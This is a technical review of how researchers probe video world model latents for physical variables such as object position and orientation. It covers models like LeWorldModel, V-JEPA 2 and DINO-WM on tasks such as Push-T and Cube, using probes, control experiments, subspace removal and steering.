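# What Video World Model Latents Encode About Task-Relevant Physical State

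## Video world models and the physical state a task needs

A video world model is a machine-learning system that predicts from video frames how a scene will change, often given the actions of a robot or another agent. Most of these systems convert each frame, or short run of frames, into an internal set of numbers called a latent, and predict how the latent will change. Engineers use the predictions to plan a robot's movements, to score videos for physical plausibility, and to estimate how well a robot's control policy would perform without running it on hardware. All of these uses depend on what the latent encodes. If it omits the angle of an object that the robot has to rotate, a score computed from the latent alone cannot distinguish a finished job from an unfinished one.

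The term "world model" is now used for many kinds of system. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model by its function. It must estimate how the external world evolves and, for manipulation, how the world evolves when the robot intervenes. Under this definition, a network that only describes the current frame is a component of a world model but not a world model itself.

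### What Push-T requires

Push-T is a standard test in robot learning in which an agent slides a T-shaped block across a flat surface onto a target of the same shape. The agent touches the block at a single point and can only push. In *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics*, Xie, Chen and Goldberg (2026) trace the task to a 2021 paper on imitation learning and credit *Diffusion Policy* (2023) with popularizing it.

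Five numbers describe the situation at any moment: the pusher's two coordinates, the block's two coordinates and the block's angle. These appear to be enough, even without velocities. Xie and colleagues had an AI coding agent write a controller that takes the five numbers as its input, and it succeeded in all 200 test episodes. The block's shape and friction also matter, but a controller can treat them as fixed because they don't change between episodes.

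The usual rule is strict, counting an episode as a success only when the block covers at least 95% of the target. A learned policy that Xie and colleagues tested covered 87.4% of the target on average but succeeded in only 62.5% of episodes. The control method in *Behavioral Denoising* (2026) succeeded from 19 of 50 starting positions and came close from 13 more. A latent that records the block's angle only roughly could therefore be accurate enough to steer the block most of the way but too coarse to confirm that it has arrived.

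Research on world models often applies a different rule. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) takes a later moment from a recorded episode as the goal. The agent succeeds if the pusher and block positions, treated as a single set of four coordinates, are within 20 pixels of their values at that moment and the block's angle is within 20 degrees. The pusher's final position matters under this rule, whereas under the coverage rule it is irrelevant once the block is in place. So task-relevant state, meaning the physical variables that determine whether a task is progressing or done, depends on the success test as well as the scene.

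Colour, lighting and background are not part of the physical state a task needs under either rule, but a model's behaviour can still depend on them. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) changed one visual property of Push-T at a time and tested how well several world models planned. With LeWorldModel, a small model that appears throughout this literature, success fell from 50.8% to 22.0% when the block's colour changed, to 12.0% when the pusher's did, and to 6.0% when the background's did.

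### How a model learns a latent

The encoder is the network that maps a frame $o_t$ to a latent $z_t$. The predictor maps that latent and an action $a_t$ to an estimate of the next latent. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, write the pair as

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}_\theta(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}_\phi(z_t, a_t).$$

Their frames measure 224 by 224 colour pixels, about 150,000 numbers, and their latents contain 192. Training compares the predicted latent with the latent of the frame that actually followed:

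$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2 .$$

On its own this loss has a trivial solution. The encoder supplies both the input and the target, so training can bring the error to zero by mapping every frame to one and the same vector, which the predictor then only has to repeat. Researchers call this collapse, and a collapsed latent holds nothing about the block or anything else. LeWorldModel guards against it with a second term:

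$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z), \qquad \lambda = 0.1 .$$

SIGReg projects a batch of latents $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the projected values along each direction depart from a standard bell curve. Collapsed latents would form a single spike in every direction and incur a large penalty. The Cramér-Wold theorem justifies using projections because it shows that two distributions are identical if they match along every direction.

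Neither term refers to the block's angle. The encoder keeps the angle only to the extent that it helps predict the next latent or spread the latents out, and only measurement can show whether the latents contain it.

### Three families of model

**Self-supervised video encoders** train on ordinary video with no record of actions. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained theirs on more than a million hours of internet video. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, the name for models that predict latents rather than pixels (LeWorldModel is another). Training hides patches of a clip and has the predictor $P$ fill in their latents:

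$$\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert_1 .$$

Here $x$ is the clip with patches missing, $y$ is the full clip, and $\Delta_y$ marks where the gaps are. The guard against collapse differs from LeWorldModel's. The targets come from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the main encoder's, and the stop-gradient operation $\mathrm{sg}$ keeps training from adjusting the targets to suit the predictions. VideoMAEv2 also trains on clips with hidden patches, but it reconstructs the missing pixels. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) points out that this loss directly rewards keeping visual detail. Pixels are also fixed targets, so the encoder has no incentive to collapse.

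**Action-conditioned latent models** train on recordings that pair frames with actions, usually from a single simulated environment. LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together, using 20,000 recorded episodes for Push-T. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead freezes DINOv2, an existing image encoder trained on a large collection of photographs, and trains only the predictor. The predictor's loss is again the squared error between predicted and actual latents, and the encoder cannot collapse because it is frozen.

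DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 also belong to this family, but they learn from other signals. Zhou and colleagues describe DreamerV3 as tying its latents to image reconstruction and reward prediction. TD-MPC2 trains its latents without reconstruction, to predict reward and value (the reward still to come). Rewards make both models specific to a task, which can be an advantage because, if the reward depends on the block's angle, training directly favors latents that keep the angle.

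**Video generators** such as Cosmos and Wan produce video for people to watch. Assran and colleagues tested a version of Cosmos that is a latent diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 20 million hours of video. In this kind of model, one network compresses video into latents and decodes latents back into pixels. A second network learns to remove noise from latents, and it generates a new video by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. The base version of Cosmos did not take robot actions as input, so Assran and colleagues had to train it further on robot recordings before they could plan with it.

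These categories overlap somewhat. V-JEPA 2-AC, from the same paper, adds an action-conditioned predictor, trained on less than 62 hours of robot video, to the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder.

A finding about one family is weak evidence about another, and differences in training loss are only part of the reason. The latents also differ in size. LeWorldModel uses 192 numbers per frame, while V-JEPA 2-AC uses a 16-by-16 grid of 1,408-number vectors, about 360,000 numbers in all, so a large latent may keep details that a small one has no room for. Generators are harder to compare because their computation runs across many denoising steps, with no single obvious place to look for a variable. Joseph and colleagues left them out of their study for this reason. The families also differ in whether they learn from actions. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) applies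 a standard result from causal inference, that a model that has only observed events may have learned which ones occur together without learning what would follow from a different action. A passive encoder could therefore represent a push accurately and still not predict the effect of pushing elsewhere.

Even prediction errors cannot be compared across model families, because JEPA errors are in latent units and generator errors are in pixels or reconstructions. Nam and colleagues therefore look at how much each model's error grows when the task changes. On a variant of Push-T called Stack-T, one-step error rose to 8 times its usual level for LeWorldModel and to only 1.36 times for IRASim, a video generator. Although IRASim's error grew less, it reached the goal in about 5% of ordinary Push-T episodes, compared with 84.7% for LeWorldModel.

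### Test environments and planning

Four small simulated environments recur in the evidence on action-conditioned models. The success tests below are from Nam and colleagues, except the one for Reacher, which is from *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) and *LeWorldModel*.

| Environment | What the agent does | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Moves a dot from one room to another through a single door | Dot within 16 pixels of the goal position |
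| Push-T | Pushes a T-shaped block | Pusher and block positions within 20 pixels of the goal, taken together; block angle within 20 degrees |
| Cube | Moves a cube with a robot arm and gripper | Cube and gripper each within 4 cm of their goal positions; gripper's rotation about the vertical axis within 0.1 radians |
| Reacher | Moves a two-joint arm in a plane | Joints match the goal configuration |

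Cube is an example of a narrow test. According to *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026), the original rule requires only that the cube's centre lie within 4 cm of its target. Neither version of the rule covers the cube's orientation, the opening of the gripper or the contact between them. The arm must hold the cube to lift it, so contact still matters during the task, but a high success rate on Cube is no evidence that a latent encodes the cube's orientation.

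Tests in these environments usually specify the goal as an image. The planner encodes the goal image to get a goal latent $z_g$ and looks for actions whose predicted outcome lies close to it, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{C} = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat z_H$ is the latent that the predictor reaches after $H$ steps, each step starting from the output of the one before. The usual search procedure is the cross-entropy method. In LeWorldModel's version it begins by sampling 300 random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution. The predictor rolls each one forward 5 steps, equivalent to 25 steps of the environment, and the planner computes the cost at the end. It keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, moves the centre and spread of the distribution to match them, and samples again. On Push-T it repeats this up to 30 times, which comes to as many as 45,000 predictor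 steps for one plan. The agent carries out the resulting actions, observes the new frame and plans again. V-JEPA 2-AC plans in much the same way but measures distance by absolute differences and executes only the first action before replanning.

The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best sequence. It also scores each sequence only by how close its predicted latent is to the goal latent, so it will favour a sequence that leaves the real block askew if the two latents are close.

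Success rates depend partly on how the test is set up. Maes and colleagues, in their *stable-worldmodel* comparison, report 94% on Push-T and 72% on Cube for LeWorldModel, and 92% and 86% for DINO-WM. Nam and colleagues measured LeWorldModel at 84.7% on Push-T and 30.7% on Cube. Their Cube test adds the gripper's pose, which may explain part of the larger gap on that task. Evaluators commonly take the start and goal from the same recording, 25 steps apart, so that the goal is reachable. Some of these pairs satisfy the test before the agent has moved, which inflates the success rate. *Action-Consequence Alignment* excludes such pairs. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) describes a similar inflation in maze tasks, where a randomly driven agent gets stuck in corners and its start and goal end up close together.

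### Three separate questions

Whether a latent can support a task breaks down into three questions, and a favourable answer to one does not settle the others.

**Is the variable in the latent?** Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to read the variable from frozen latents. On TwoRoom, a linear probe recovers the agent's position from LeWorldModel's latents almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996. LeWorldModel nevertheless reached only about 87% of goals there, while the competing methods reached 97% to 100%, according to published figures cited in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026). Maes and colleagues conclude that the shortfall comes from the dynamics or the planning, not from missing information. The published figures show a gap, but its size is less certain. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* eventually reproduced the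 result, but three of its four training runs at first appeared not to converge, and the planning figures for three runs turned out to be worthless.

**Does the model use the variable?** A predictor can reach low error by relying on patterns in its training data. In expert recordings of Push-T, a pusher far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a predictor can forecast the approach while largely ignoring the action it receives. Nam and colleagues found this reduced sensitivity to actions in LeWorldModel. When the agent had to avoid the block, LeWorldModel's success rate dropped from 84.7% to 27.3%, although the task involved only familiar positions and movements. Another model with the same type of predictor, but with a training loss that requires the agent's action to be recoverable from its latents, stayed at about 85%. Tests of whether a model uses a variable rely on interventions,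 which are deliberate changes to a latent or an action that should alter the prediction in a known way.

Distance to a goal latent adds up differences in everything the latent contains, so the variable that decides success may contribute little to the total. Nam and colleagues replaced the encoder with the simulator's own record of the state, which gave the predictor a complete and exact state of 15 numbers on Cube. One such model reached 30.0% of its goals, while a model working from pixels reached 72.7%. Nam and colleagues caution that the two models differ in more than their inputs, so the comparison does not show that learned latents are better than true states. But besides positions, the planner's objective in the exact-state model included the cube's orientation and the gripper's velocity and contact, which the success test ignores. This may partly explain why the model missed most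 of its goals despite having complete information.

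## How a latent is tested for physical content

Researchers can train a probe only if they know the variable's true value in each example. Most studies therefore use simulators, which can record every object's position, angle and contacts along with the frames.

### A probing experiment, step by step

In *RigidBench*, Jain and Wu (2026) ran a typical experiment on Wan 2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters. They froze the model so that the experiment could not alter its latents, passed simulated videos of falling, bouncing and colliding objects through it, and recorded the output of each of its 30 layers.

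Each recording is a grid of vectors called tokens, with one token for each small region of the image at each time step. A probe needs a single vector per example. The simulator's records show which regions an object covers, so Jain and Wu averaged the tokens in that set, $M$:

$$h = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} h_i .$$

Joseph and colleagues mostly average over every token in a clip. This requires no knowledge of where the objects are, but it can lose spatial and temporal detail, so they also use a probe that keeps the tokens separate. LeWorldModel produces one vector per frame, so it needs no pooling.

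The simplest probe is linear. Given latents $h_n$ and true values $s_n$, ridge regression chooses the weights $W$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_n \lVert s_n - W h_n - b \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_2^2 .$$

The second term keeps the weights small, which helps when a latent has many correlated entries. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) sets $\lambda$ to $10^{-4}$. An MLP probe (short for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) adds a nonlinear step:

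$$\hat s = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 h + b_1) + b_2 .$$

Jain and Wu's version reduces 3,072 numbers to 64 before making its prediction.

The probe then has to predict the variable on data it has not seen. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if frames from one episode are in both the training and test data, a probe can score well just by matching each test frame to its neighbour. Researchers usually prevent this by splitting the data by whole episodes. Jain and Wu used 4,000 videos to train their probes, 500 for validation and 500 for the test, and kept everything from one video in the same group.

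The score is normally R², computed on the test data:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (s_n - \hat s_n)^2}{\sum_n (s_n - \bar s)^2},$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean of the true values. A probe that always guesses the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. When *Decision-Metric Alignment* trained LeWorldModel without the term that prevents collapse, a linear probe for the Push-T state scored −6.14.

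A probe can have a high R² and still be too inaccurate for the task. Suppose a block's position along one axis has a variance of 100 cm² in the test data, and the probe's mean squared error is 4 cm². R² is then 1 − 4/100 = 0.96, and the typical error is the square root of 4 cm², or 2 cm. If the task requires the block to be within 1 cm of its target, the probe's estimates can't reliably show whether the task is done. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, about 62% of the estimates would be off by more than 1 cm. For 95% of them to be within 1 cm, R² would have to be about 0.997.

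R² depends on how much the variable varies in the test data. A 2 cm error gives an R² of 0.75 if the variance is 16 cm², and a higher R² if the variance is larger, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting the average error in physical units and as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets.

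### What a gap between linear and MLP probes means

When a linear probe succeeds, the variable changes steadily along a fixed direction in the latent space. When only an MLP probe succeeds, the latent contains the variable but encodes it nonlinearly, and Maes and colleagues call such a variable potentially entangled. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed an example of the second case using CartPole, a simulated cart that has to swing a pole upright. They passed the true state through an invertible nonlinear function, which preserves all the information. The linear probe did poorly, while the MLP probe stayed at an R² of 1.

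LeWorldModel shows a milder gap on Push-T. *Sub-JEPA* (2026) reports a mean squared error for the block's angle of 0.187 with a linear probe and 0.022 with an MLP. The corresponding correlations, 0.902 and 0.989, imply that these errors are fractions of the angle's variance, so R² rises from about 0.81 to 0.98. If the angles were spread evenly over a full turn, the typical errors would be about 45 and 15 degrees, on either side of the 20-degree tolerance in the common Push-T test. (The real spread may well be narrower, which would shrink both.)

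Part of a gap like this can come from how the researcher encodes the target. Angles of 359 degrees and 1 degree describe nearly the same pose but are far apart as numbers. A linear probe that predicts the raw angle will make errors near the point where it wraps around, even if the latents trace a perfect circle. Joseph and colleagues avoid this problem by having their direction probes predict the sine and cosine of the angle.

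The choice of probe can also change which model looks better. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) trains a variant of LeWorldModel to predict the results of several actions at once. The original model does better on the block's angle under a linear probe, but the variant does better under an MLP. A claim that one model encodes the angle better is incomplete unless it specifies the probe.

An MLP probe can do some of the extraction itself, so a more powerful probe is not always a better test. Jain and Wu showed this by probing a copy of Wan's network with random weights. For object position, the average R² was 0.39 with a linear probe and 0.77 with an MLP, compared with 0.71 and 0.88 for the trained network. Training thus appears to add 0.32 to the linear probe's score but only 0.11 to the MLP's, because the MLP can recover much of the position from the spatial layout of the input.

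Some studies test the latent's geometry without training a probe. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, trained LeWorldModel on a scene with two balls, one that moves on its own and one that the agent controls. They took pairs of frames and compared the distance between the latents with the distance each ball had moved. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the independent ball and −0.0008 for the controlled one. The near-zero correlation is a serious problem for a planner that relies on latent distance, but it is weaker evidence that the controlled ball's position is missing from the latent, because a variable that contributes very little to the overall distance could still be decodable.

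### Controls for a probe

The random network is one of four useful controls, and each rules out a different explanation for a probe's score.

Shuffling the training labels breaks any link between the latents and the variable, so a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0 on the test data. A clearly positive score would point to a fault in the procedure. All of Jain and Wu's shuffled position probes scored within about 0.01 of 0. This is reassuring about the procedure, but it does not show that the model learned anything, since the random network passes the same check.

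Applying the same probe to an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the probe's performance comes from the input and architecture alone. The evidence for learning is how much better the probe performs on the trained model.

Another control for motion is an encoder that sees only one frame. A single frame with no motion blur does not show velocity directly. If a probe can still predict velocity well from this encoder's latents, something visible in the frame must correlate with velocity in that dataset.

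The remaining control measures how well the variable can be recovered from the observations themselves. A low probe score may mean that the latent lacks the variable or that the video never revealed it. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, compare each probe with a network trained directly on the sensor readings, and caution that a gap between the two does not prove the latent has discarded the information.

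### Decoding a variable through a correlate

Even with these controls, a probe may succeed by reading a different variable that happens to vary with the intended one. In a dataset where every ball falls from rest at a height of 1 metre, a ball's speed after falling a distance $d$ is $\sqrt{2gd}$, so a ball that has dropped 20 cm is always moving at about 2 metres per second. A probe could then predict speed accurately from an encoder that stores only height, but it would fail on balls thrown upwards.

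Push-T recordings carry a similar risk. An expert's pusher spends much of each episode close to the block, so a probe could roughly estimate the block's position from a latent that encoded only the pusher's position. Placing the pusher and block independently in the test data would expose this.

When researchers cannot collect new data, they can subtract what the correlate $c$ already predicts and probe for the remainder:

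$$\tilde s = s - \mathbb{E}[s \mid c].$$

Researchers can only rule out correlates they have thought of and measured, which is harder with real video. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) sorted V-JEPA 2's latents into eight discrete symbols without using labels, then compared pairs of human activities chosen to differ in grasp angle, object shape or timing. Symbol frequencies differed between the two activities in each pair. But the activities can also differ in setting, clothing and camera position, so the result doesn't establish that the latents encode grasp angle. The effect was also small, at 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information out of a possible 3.

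### Removing a subspace

A more basic limit of probes is that they test only the latent, not how the model predicts or plans with it. In another CartPole test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the true state as the latent and added noise to the predicted transitions. Both kinds of probe kept an R² of 1 while the planner's reward fell. Trained models can also perform differently despite similar probe scores. *Decision-Metric Alignment* compared four versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T whose probe scores differed by less than 0.03, but whose success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%.

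Interventions test what the model does with the information. One approach is to delete the variable from the latent and see whether the model gets worse. Iterative nullspace projection does this in steps:

1. Fit a linear probe for the variable.
2. Find the directions in latent space that the probe uses, and remove them from every latent.
3. Fit a new probe to what is left, and repeat until new probes fail.

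If the columns of $B$ are the collected directions, each of unit length and at right angles to the others, the edited latent is

$$h' = h - BB^\top h .$$

$B^\top h$ measures how far $h$ extends along each direction, and multiplying by $B$ turns those measurements into a vector to subtract from $h$. Jain and Wu stopped removing directions when a new position probe explained less than 5% of the variance in its training data, or after 30 rounds. This removed 23 to 50 of Wan's 3,072 dimensions. They then let the network continue from the edited latents and measured how much its loss rose.

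A rise alone proves little, because deleting almost anything from a network will do some damage. The obvious comparison is to remove the same number of random directions. But 34 random directions out of 3,072 contain only about 1% of the variance on average, whereas directions that encode position may contain far more. The random control is therefore too easy to beat. Jain and Wu added a second control that removes equal variance. If the position directions account for variance $V_p$, they take the smallest number of principal components (the directions along which the latents vary most) whose variances $\lambda_i$ add up to at least $V_p$, and shrink the latent along them by the fraction

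$$\alpha = 1 - \sqrt{1 - V_p / \textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i}\,,$$

which removes exactly $V_p$. In Wan, removing the position directions raised the loss far more than either control did.

A result like this shows that the model's computation depends on the removed directions, but not necessarily because they encode position. The same directions may carry something that varies with position, such as an object's apparent size. A null result is also ambiguous, because the procedure removes only what linear probes can find, and the model may hold another copy in a nonlinear form or in other tokens.

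Researchers also need random subspaces for comparison when they measure how much two variables overlap in the latent. At one layer of V-JEPA 2, the directions that encode a ball's direction of motion captured 12.9% of the subspace that separates physically possible clips from impossible ones. A random subspace of the same size (136 of the latent's 1,024 dimensions) would capture 13.3%, so Joseph and colleagues treat the overlap as chance rather than evidence of a shared mechanism.

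### Steering along a direction

Steering changes the variable instead of deleting it. The researcher adds a multiple of some direction $v$, often taken from a probe's weights, to the latent:

$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

If the model's output then changes in the expected way, and equally large steps in random directions have no such effect, the direction causally influences the output. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give. However, the model may not rely on that direction for ordinary inputs, particularly if $\alpha$ is so large that no real video would produce the edited latent.

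What an editing test shows depends on which output it measures. Joseph and colleagues edited V-JEPA 2's latents so that balls moving in eight directions would all register as moving at 90 degrees, then checked the result with a second probe trained on different videos. The average distance between this probe's readings and the target angle fell from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees when they edited along the directions of 20 successive probes, but stayed above 50 degrees with five or fewer. This is good evidence that the edit reached a representation of direction that both sets of probes share, but the test did not measure whether V-JEPA 2's own predictions would change accordingly.

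*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) reports a larger effect. Adding or subtracting a single vector drove the estimated probability that a clip was physically impossible to 1 or 0. The same vector had no effect on the classification when inserted at layers 6 to 11, so a failure to steer at one layer is weak evidence about the others.

Steering can also fail because features may change along a curve rather than a straight line. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports that the features of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE v2 follow smooth curves as a camera moves, and that edits along the curve track the motion more coherently than straight-line edits. The evidence is fairly informal, since it comes from looking at which real clips lie nearest to the edited features.

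### Blocking attention

Attention ablation disables part of the computation without directly editing the latents. V-JEPA 2 is a transformer, a type of network in which each token receives information from other tokens in proportion to a set of attention weights. Joseph and colleagues set the weights between nearby tokens to zero in layers about a third of the way through the encoder and rescaled the remaining weights.

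Blocking links within three image patches and one time step cut the R² for motion direction from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy at telling possible clips from impossible ones fell from 78.3% to 61.7%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy at classifying still photographs barely changed (33.7% to 33.1%), which suggests that the damage was specific. The widest block cut photograph accuracy to 11.2%, so that setting damaged the encoder more generally.

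The experiment supports the claim that the encoder needs local attention to construct direction of motion. It does not show where the encoder stores direction or whether later predictions depend on it. Still photographs are a lenient comparison because they contain no motion for attention across time to detect. Blocking an equal number of randomly chosen links would be a stricter comparison.

### The fluid study *Readable Is Not Steerable*

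In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) applied many of these controls at once and committed to hypotheses, decision rules and analysis code before opening the test data. The study uses small encoders and two-dimensional fluid flow on a 64-by-64 grid, with no objects, contacts or robot actions, so it cannot settle whether LeWorldModel or V-JEPA 2 encodes a block's pose. It is relevant to how much a good probe score proves.

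The main hypothesis was that a JEPA trained to predict the flow would organise its latents around physical quantities better than an untrained network. Modgil compared six models with the same encoder design, repeating the training three times for each model that was trained. The table gives average R² for four of the probed quantities. Enstrophy measures the total strength of rotation in the fluid, and the Okubo–Weiss fraction is the share of the area where rotation dominates.

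| Model | Training | Enstrophy (log) | Vortex count (log) | Okubo–Weiss fraction | Viscosity (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA | Predicts latents of later frames | 0.930 | 0.752 | 0.507 | 0.457 |
| Pooled JEPA | Same, but predicts one averaged vector | 0.862 | 0.637 | 0.423 | 0.317 |
| Pixel predictor | Predicts the later velocity field | 0.890 | 0.521 | 0.270 | 0.710 |
| Non-physical JEPA | Same as JEPA, on invented dynamics | 0.956 | 0.789 | 0.504 | 0.522 |
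| Static VICReg | Matches altered copies of a single frame | 0.973 | 0.842 | 0.673 | 0.699 |
| Untrained | None | 0.727 | 0.531 | 0.456 | 0.481 |

Modgil set three criteria for the JEPA:

- **Structure:** it had to beat the untrained network clearly on at least three of five quantities, one of which had to be the Okubo–Weiss fraction. A clear win meant a gain of at least 0.20 in R², or half the unexplained variance removed, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.
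- **Hidden parameter:** a probe given two consecutive frames' latents had to recover viscosity with an R² of at least 0.6, and at least 0.3 above the untrained network.
- **Prominence:** one of the three latent directions that change most slowly over time had to correlate with enstrophy at 0.8 or more. The untrained network had to stay below 0.8 and trail by at least 0.1, again with an interval that excluded zero.

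The JEPA failed all three criteria. It clearly won on three quantities, but its gain on the Okubo–Weiss fraction was only 0.051, and it scored below the untrained network on viscosity and prominence. The verdict under the pre-registered rules was "not supported".

Without the requirement on the Okubo–Weiss fraction, the verdict would have been "partially supported", but two models that were never trained on real fluid dynamics would have passed the same structure test. The non-physical JEPA was trained on the same starting fields, evolved under arbitrary linear rules, and it beat the ordinary JEPA on enstrophy and vortex count. The static model was not trained on any frame sequences, and it had the best score on all five structure quantities.

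These comparisons are not perfectly matched. The invented dynamics change more slowly from frame to frame, which makes prediction easier, and the static model trains on shifted and rotated copies that the JEPA never sees. Four of the five structure quantities can be computed from a single frame, so a static model can be expected to support probes for them. The fifth, the rate at which the flow loses energy, also depends on viscosity. Viscosity is a better test of dynamics, and the static model outperforms the JEPA on it too. However, Modgil adjusted only the structure scores for elapsed time, so a correlate of viscosity may have helped the viscosity probes. Even so, comparing the JEPA only with the untrained network could easily have led someone to credit its gains to learned physics.

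The steering result is exploratory, not pre-registered, and involves different models. Modgil took 21 autoencoders and pixel predictors, whose decoders turn latents back into a flow field, and moved each model's latents along four principal components. None of the 84 directions changed the decoded field by the required 0.1 log units per standard deviation, or roughly 10%. Modgil also fitted a direction to predict spectral shape, which describes how the flow's energy is divided between large and small swirls. The predictions had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the true values, but moving latents along this direction barely changed the decoded flow. An untrained encoder supported a correlation of 0.96, so training contributed little to the readout's accuracy.

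Modgil then tried to build a model that could be steered. Its decoder receives information through a main pathway and through a small code meant to act as a set of dials. In the pre-registered test, the main pathway received a deliberately distorted copy of spectral shape, and a working dial for shape appeared in three of five training runs, one fewer than required. With an undistorted copy, no shape dial appeared in any of three runs. Modgil interprets this to mean that the decoder takes a property from whichever route is more reliable. If so, a direction can encode a variable almost perfectly and still have no effect, because the decoder gets that information elsewhere.

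## Object position and orientation

Probes recover object position almost perfectly from most of the latents researchers have tested. Results for orientation are much more uneven. Probes can usually decode the angle of the block in Push-T, but for several models they recover almost nothing about the cube's orientation in the Cube task.

### LeWorldModel, PLDM and DINO-WM

Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel alongside DINO-WM and PLDM. Like LeWorldModel, PLDM is a JEPA that learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels, but it prevents collapse with several loss terms that keep the latents varied. The table gives the correlation between each probe's predictions and the true values, first for a linear probe and then for an MLP. The end-effector is the gripper end of the robot arm, and yaw is rotation about the vertical axis.

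| Task | Variable | DINO-WM | PLDM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Agent position | 0.824 / 0.999 | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.996 / 1.000 |
| Push-T | Pusher position | 0.977 / 0.999 | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.974 / 0.998 |
| Push-T | Block position | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.986 / 0.999 |
| Push-T | Block angle | 0.979 / 0.995 | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.902 / 0.990 |
| Cube | End-effector position | 0.996 / 0.999 | 0.974 / 0.993 | 0.991 / 0.998 |
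| Cube | Block position | 0.991 / 0.998 | 0.985 / 0.999 | 0.997 / 0.999 |
| Cube | End-effector yaw | 0.828 / 0.917 | 0.056 / 0.117 | 0.124 / 0.213 |
| Cube | Block yaw | 0.176 / 0.304 | 0.061 / 0.106 | 0.062 / 0.164 |

LeWorldModel matches or beats PLDM in every row. DINO-WM scores best on angle and yaw, which Maes and colleagues attribute to its encoder's training on about 124 million varied images.

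Correlation overstates the accuracy of some of DINO-WM's linear probes, because it measures whether predictions rise and fall with the true values but ignores errors of scale and offset. For the pusher's position, DINO-WM's linear probe has a correlation of 0.977 but a mean squared error of 1.888, on a scale where always guessing the mean would score about 1. LeWorldModel's linear probe has an error of 0.052. With an MLP probe, the errors are nearly equal, at 0.003 for DINO-WM and 0.004 for LeWorldModel.

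### Two later variants

*Fast LeWorldModel* keeps LeWorldModel's encoder design but changes what the predictor forecasts. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drops SIGReg and instead trains a small network to infer the agent's actions from the difference between two latents. Both papers compare their variant with LeWorldModel. Each arrow in the table runs from LeWorldModel's correlation to the variant's.

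| Variant | Task and variable | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast LeWorldModel | Push-T, pusher position | 0.974 → 0.976 | 0.998 → 1.000 |
| Fast LeWorldModel | Push-T, block position | 0.986 → 0.987 | 0.999 → 1.000 |
| Fast LeWorldModel | Push-T, block angle | 0.902 → 0.828 | 0.990 → 0.995 |
| Delta-JEPA | TwoRoom, agent position | 0.950 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 1.000 |
| Delta-JEPA | Push-T, pusher position | 0.991 → 0.998 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
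| Delta-JEPA | Push-T, block position | 0.979 → 0.929 | 0.999 → 0.994 |
| Delta-JEPA | Push-T, block angle | 0.998 → 0.995 | 1.000 → 1.000 |
| Delta-JEPA | Cube, end-effector position | 0.739 → 0.997 | 0.897 → 1.000 |
| Delta-JEPA | Cube, block position | 0.765 → 0.983 | 0.885 → 0.997 |
| Delta-JEPA | Cube, block yaw | −0.294 → 0.241 | −0.076 → 0.232 |

Fast LeWorldModel barely changes how well position can be read from the latents. For the block's angle, one probe shows an improvement and the other does not. On the tasks in the table, Delta-JEPA makes the position of the part that the actions move directly, such as the pusher or the end-effector, easier to read linearly. But on Reacher, the linear correlation for the position of the arm's tip was lower for Delta-JEPA (0.777) than for LeWorldModel (0.869). Delta-JEPA also makes the cube's position easier to read, but it makes the Push-T block's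 position harder to read, raising the linear probe's squared error from 0.041 to 0.189. Planning success on Push-T still rose from 84.5% to 89.1%.

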